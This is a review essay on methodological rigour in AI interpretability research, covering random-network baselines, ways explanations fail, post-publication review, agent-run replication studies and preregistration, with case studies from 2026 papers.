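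The sentiment result shows only that this test could not detect anything BERT's trained layers had added to what random layers preserve. The activations may still contain information about sentiment. With a threshold of 0.05, a random network can pass the test up to one time in twenty. The test therefore does not eliminate dead salmons completely, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests it does when all the weights are random.

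### Four ways to be wrong

Random networks address only some of the ways an explanation can fail. Méloux and colleagues separate four, and earlier disputes supply examples of each:

| Failure | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The result changes with the sample or settings | Circuits that change when researchers resample the prompts | Repeat the analysis and report the variation |
| Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | One score per pixel, when the pixels matter in combination | Report how much error remains |
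| Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Several circuits that each compute XOR | Run more discriminating interventions, or report every explanation that fits |
| The measurement does not match the claim | A successful probe, presented as evidence that the model uses a property | Compare with computational nulls and narrow the claim |

They consider the third failure, non-identifiability, the most fundamental. In their example, which resembles the two redundant heads described earlier, components A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Preferring the smaller circuit does not single out one explanation, because a circuit with only A and one with only B fit equally well and are the same size.

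Interventions can rule out the incomplete circuits. If a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. The researchers knew where to intervene in this network, but they acknowledge that finding the right interventions in a large model is an open problem.

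Their reporting procedure follows from this analysis. Researchers should state which behaviour they are explaining, on which inputs, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. They should then report the remaining error and its uncertainty, compare the result with computational nulls, and say which other explanations they have not ruled out. A researcher could still choose a task that favours a preferred explanation, but readers would see the choice. The procedure does not apply to exploratory work or to studies of what people understand.

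### Rating whole methods

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* instead sets three scientific criteria. An interpretation should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted experiment could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism turns up in repeated runs and under small changes. It should also be predictive, meaning that it can be used to predict what will happen in untested conditions.

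Suppose a translation model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article "el", and one neuron controls that choice. If every doctor in the test sentences is a man and every man is a doctor, "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" explain the results equally well. Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Testing the neuron on sentences about women who are doctors, or men who are not, would distinguish the two explanations.

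The paper rates four families of methods and finds that none meets all three criteria:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks that must base their decisions on concepts experts have named in advance, such as visible signs of disease in an X-ray. They do well on falsifiability because an expert can correct a concept the model got wrong and see whether the decision changes.

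The table is a useful summary of opinion, but falsifiability is a property of claims more than of methods. Jain and Wallace tested the claim that highly weighted words explain a model's output and found evidence against it, so at least one claim about attention was falsifiable. Probing gets its best mark for reproducibility, but a probing result can be reproduced reliably without showing whether the model uses the property the probe detects.

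### Reviewing studies after publication

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues called for a public platform where researchers could keep reviewing a study after publication. They begin with the dispute over how small networks combine mathematical groups, which peer review had failed to prevent. The platform would hold the failed replications, partial results and short criticisms that now get lost in chat servers and social media threads. Users would turn recurring criticisms into guidelines, and anyone could challenge a guideline with evidence.

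They offer some first guidelines, each aimed at a known mistake:

| Mistake | What a reviewer should look for |
|---|---|
| An explanation looks plausible but fails on other data | Tests on altered inputs and on data held back from development |
| Hand-picked examples | Random examples or the whole dataset, with failures reported |
| No sanity check | Worse results on random models or shuffled labels |
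| Only correlational evidence | Ablation, patching or another intervention |

These four checks put the main lessons of the previous eight years in a form that a reviewer could use, but they are vague. They don't define how much worse "worse results" must be, and some of the frozen autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained came close to ordinary ones on one score but were far from them on another. The checks also don't include testing a rival explanation by the same measure, which was needed in the group dispute.

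Lan and colleagues also want software that traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If someone refuted one of those assumptions, the software would mark the claim as doubtful and alert anyone following the claim. They expect AI agents to do much of the tracing, with people checking the results. The software would also reward reviewers with a public record of their reviews, because researchers now gain little from checking other people's work.

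### Repeating published studies

Psychologists learned how unreliable their literature was by repeating published experiments. In one large project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). Lan and colleagues mention an organization with a similar purpose, Second Look Research, which aims to produce open-source replications of work in mechanistic interpretability and AI safety.

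AI agents could make replication take much less work. In *Mechanist* (August 2026), Wang, Fang and colleagues described a system of agents that proposes explanations of AI models, designs and runs experiments, and checks the results. To measure its reliability, they gave it the main claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers but withheld the papers and their code, so it had to design its own experiments. They gave the same task to the coding agent Claude Code and to an earlier system called AI Scientist.

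Three human experts and two language models then graded each attempt. The human experts gave Mechanist 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. These scores were roughly 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code's and 31% to 38% higher than AI Scientist's. The language models also ranked Mechanist first overall, but by a smaller margin. Wang, Fang and colleagues suggest that the experts were better at noticing subtle mistakes.

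These scores measure the quality of the agents' experiments, not the share of the 16 claims that held up, so they cannot be compared with psychology's 36%. The design also has a weakness as a replication, because an agent that knows the expected conclusion may look for evidence that supports it. An alternative would be to give the agent the question without the answer, or to include some false claims and count how many it rejects.

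An unsuccessful attempt to reproduce a study is also not necessarily evidence against it. AI Scientist often ran out of its budget because of missing software or unusual file layouts, and these problems don't show whether the study's findings are correct.

### Preregistration reaches machine learning

Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which version works, a common cause of false results. They write down their hypotheses, experiments and analysis beforehand, and report any later changes. According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), they usually post the plan on a public website that timestamps it.

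Clinical researchers adopted preregistration first, and psychologists took it up widely after their replication crisis. In machine learning, the organizers of a 2020 NeurIPS workshop had reviewers judge papers that contained a plan but no results. They hoped to encourage researchers to publish negative results, since groups that never hear of a failure tend to repeat it. According to the description of a follow-up, NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, the field still had little experience with the practice.

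Preregistration was also rare in natural language processing. For *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg and colleagues (2021) searched the field's main archive and found four papers that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared a preregistered plan of their own. They proposed questions for researchers to answer in advance, such as what data they would use and how they would test each hypothesis. They also recommended registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever it finds.

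In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos had asked for specific, falsifiable hypotheses in interpretability research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes preregistration among the practices that would let results accumulate across studies. Lan and colleagues want auditing software to show whether a hypothesis came before or after the data.

Vaccaro makes the most detailed case, though for experiments on the behaviour of AI agents. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates towards a number just mentioned. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing the right combination.

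Interpretability researchers have similar freedom. Miller and colleagues listed six choices that affect a circuit's faithfulness score. Even with two options for each, a researcher could calculate 64 scores for the same circuit and publish only one.

### A prediction that came out backwards

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, tested a geometric idea about Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Imagine carrying a pair of directions around a tiny loop in the model's activation space, while measuring lengths and angles as the next layer transforms them. When the loop closes, the pair may have turned by an angle θ. If the loop encloses an area A, its holonomy is

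H = |θ|/A

Richards predicted more holonomy where meaning is concentrated. The test compared planes through two features active on the same passage of text with planes through one active and one inactive feature. The plan fixed the sample of 390 passages, the analysis, and a rule that only an increase of at least 25% would count. The data would support the prediction if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above that threshold, and the prediction would fail if the whole interval lay below it.

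Holonomy was about a quarter lower on the planes with two active features (interval 14% to 36%). Because the plan had fixed the predicted direction, Richards could not claim that the theory had implied a decrease all along. The prediction counted as "falsified" under the study's rule, though a precise finding of no difference would have counted as falsified too. A second prediction, that holonomy would rise with another measure of size, also counted as falsified even though its interval included zero.

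Although the study was preregistered, the cause of the decrease remained unclear. The planes with two active features used the strongest pair available, so the decrease could be due to how strongly the features were active rather than what they meant. In a check added later, Richards found that distortion in the measuring procedure was associated with about 40% of the variation in the difference.

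Richards also changed the plan once, because an early estimate of how much holonomy varies came from the wrong point in the model. Richards repeated the estimate on passages set aside for the purpose, recalculated the sample size and froze the plan again before measuring the main sample.

### Plans that caught a faulty test, and plans that did not

Registering a plan in advance can also reveal that the test itself is broken. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) investigated whether a model computes an intermediate number that it never writes down. A probe might detect such a number only because the activations contain copies of the digits in the question. Merin designed a test to distinguish computed numbers from copied digits, and registered a positive control in which the model was just about to write the number and so must have computed it.

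The test failed the control. Without that control, Merin might have taken negative results elsewhere as evidence that models do not compute the number. Merin replaced the test with one that uses a different measure, froze that version, and tried it on new controls. The new test passed two and gave no false positives on 420 artificial datasets that contained no computed number. Merin had to change one control after its result was known, because the model answered only 78% of the problems correctly and the plan required 80%. Merin reports this change and marks which of the other analyses were not in the plan.

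Setting a threshold in advance is useful only if the result could miss it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four numerical standards for a complete explanation of a small transformer. Two required the predicted effects of patching and ablation to correlate above 0.99 with the measured effects. But McCann made the predictions with integrated gradients, whose scores must add up to the full change in the output, so when the method was applied to one component at a time, the prediction was mathematically guaranteed to equal the measurement, apart from rounding. McCann acknowledges that these tests, and a third, were trivial within a single model. The explanation narrowly missed the fourth standard, the only demanding one. When McCann used one network's results to predict the effects in others trained separately, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

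Preregistration does not catch ordinary errors either. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, Lu (2026) had an AI agent run preregistered tests of whether ideas from physics could shrink language models. One analysis measured how attention weakens with distance between words. An early version reported that a particular curve fitted 15 of 16 attention heads, but on average 84% of the positions in the data were padding, meaningless tokens that fill up short texts. With the padding removed, that curve fitted best in only four heads. The prediction under test still failed after this correction.

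Lu's record has a different strength because it includes all 18 studies the programme completed, 17 of which had negative results. Most interpretability papers give no such count, so readers cannot tell how many attempts failed before one succeeded.

### Who can vouch for the date

"Preregistered" can describe very different records. The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of prompts for language models, is in a private repository. The paper prints the plan's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A reader with a copy can check it against the hash, but the paper acknowledges that only the researchers' own records show when they wrote the plan.

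Richards released the full history of the Gemma repository. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, also released the full history of its plan. It reports that two of the seven results that would have counted strongly against its predictions occurred. A released history lets readers compare the plan with the paper. But dates in a repository normally come from the researcher's computer, whose clock the researcher can set to any time. Uploading the plan to a public site before the experiment would provide outside evidence of its date.

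| Record | Who supplies the date | Who can read the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Private repository | The researcher | The researcher, unless they release it |
| Repository released with the paper | The researcher | Anyone, after release |
| Registry, such as the Open Science Framework | The registry | Anyone, once it is public |

Researchers who fear that a rival will take their idea can register a plan without making it public immediately. According to van Miltenburg and colleagues, the Open Science Framework can keep a plan private for up to four years, and another registry, AsPredicted, can do so indefinitely. The researchers still get an independent record of when they registered the plan.

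Lu had meant to go further, with a program that would block publication unless a plan predated the results. Lu later discovered that nobody had connected the program to the agent and found no sign that it had ever run, so the dated files served only as a record.

### Objections to registering plans

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, whose work inspired much of the movement, doubted that they could preregister most of their own applied research, because their best hypotheses came from looking at the data. Much interpretability research also finds its hypotheses this way. For example, nobody could have preregistered a prediction about the code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet before researchers found it.

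Supporters reply that researchers can explore freely if they label the work as exploratory, and can then register a test of what they found on new data. Such tests are easier to run on neural networks than on most things scientists study, since a researcher can write new prompts or train another network from a different seed. This is a good reply for claims about a model's typical behaviour. It helps less when the discovery is a single feature in a single model, because the researcher may have already tried the obvious follow-up tests informally.

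Another objection is that experiments on models are too quick and easy to run for registration to mean much. A medical researcher cannot easily run a trial in secret and register it afterwards, but someone with an open model can try fifty analyses in an afternoon, register the one that worked, and run it again. Vaccaro argues that the ease of searching for a good result is a reason to register. Researchers using Vaccaro's template list the models and prompts they have already tried and confirm that they have not yet collected the main data.

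A dishonest researcher can still leave things out. When experiments are this easy to run, a stronger safeguard is to have someone else choose the new prompts or models. Releasing the code makes this easier but does not replace it, because the code for the final analysis does not include the versions that failed.

Checklists have a similar weakness. Lan and colleagues say that their guidelines should be one part of a wider judgement, and warn that passing a checklist may give a study a false appearance of rigour. McCann's trivial thresholds show that this can happen even when the researcher is candid, because a reviewer who checked only whether they were set in advance would have approved all four.

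### Adoption by 2026

Few of these proposals have become requirements. Lan and colleagues found no auditing standard that the field widely accepts and consistently enforces, and their platform had no users when they proposed it. In a paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Vaccaro was still asking conferences in 2026 to make authors say whether they had preregistered their studies. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no journal in natural language processing that offered registered reports. Conferences in that field had made more progress with reporting checklists, and one required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist in 2020.

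Individual researchers have moved faster than institutions. Richards, Merin and McCann all describe themselves as independent researchers, and Lu is a physicist. Random baselines have spread more widely than preregistration, probably because researchers can add a baseline to a finished study but have to preregister before they start.
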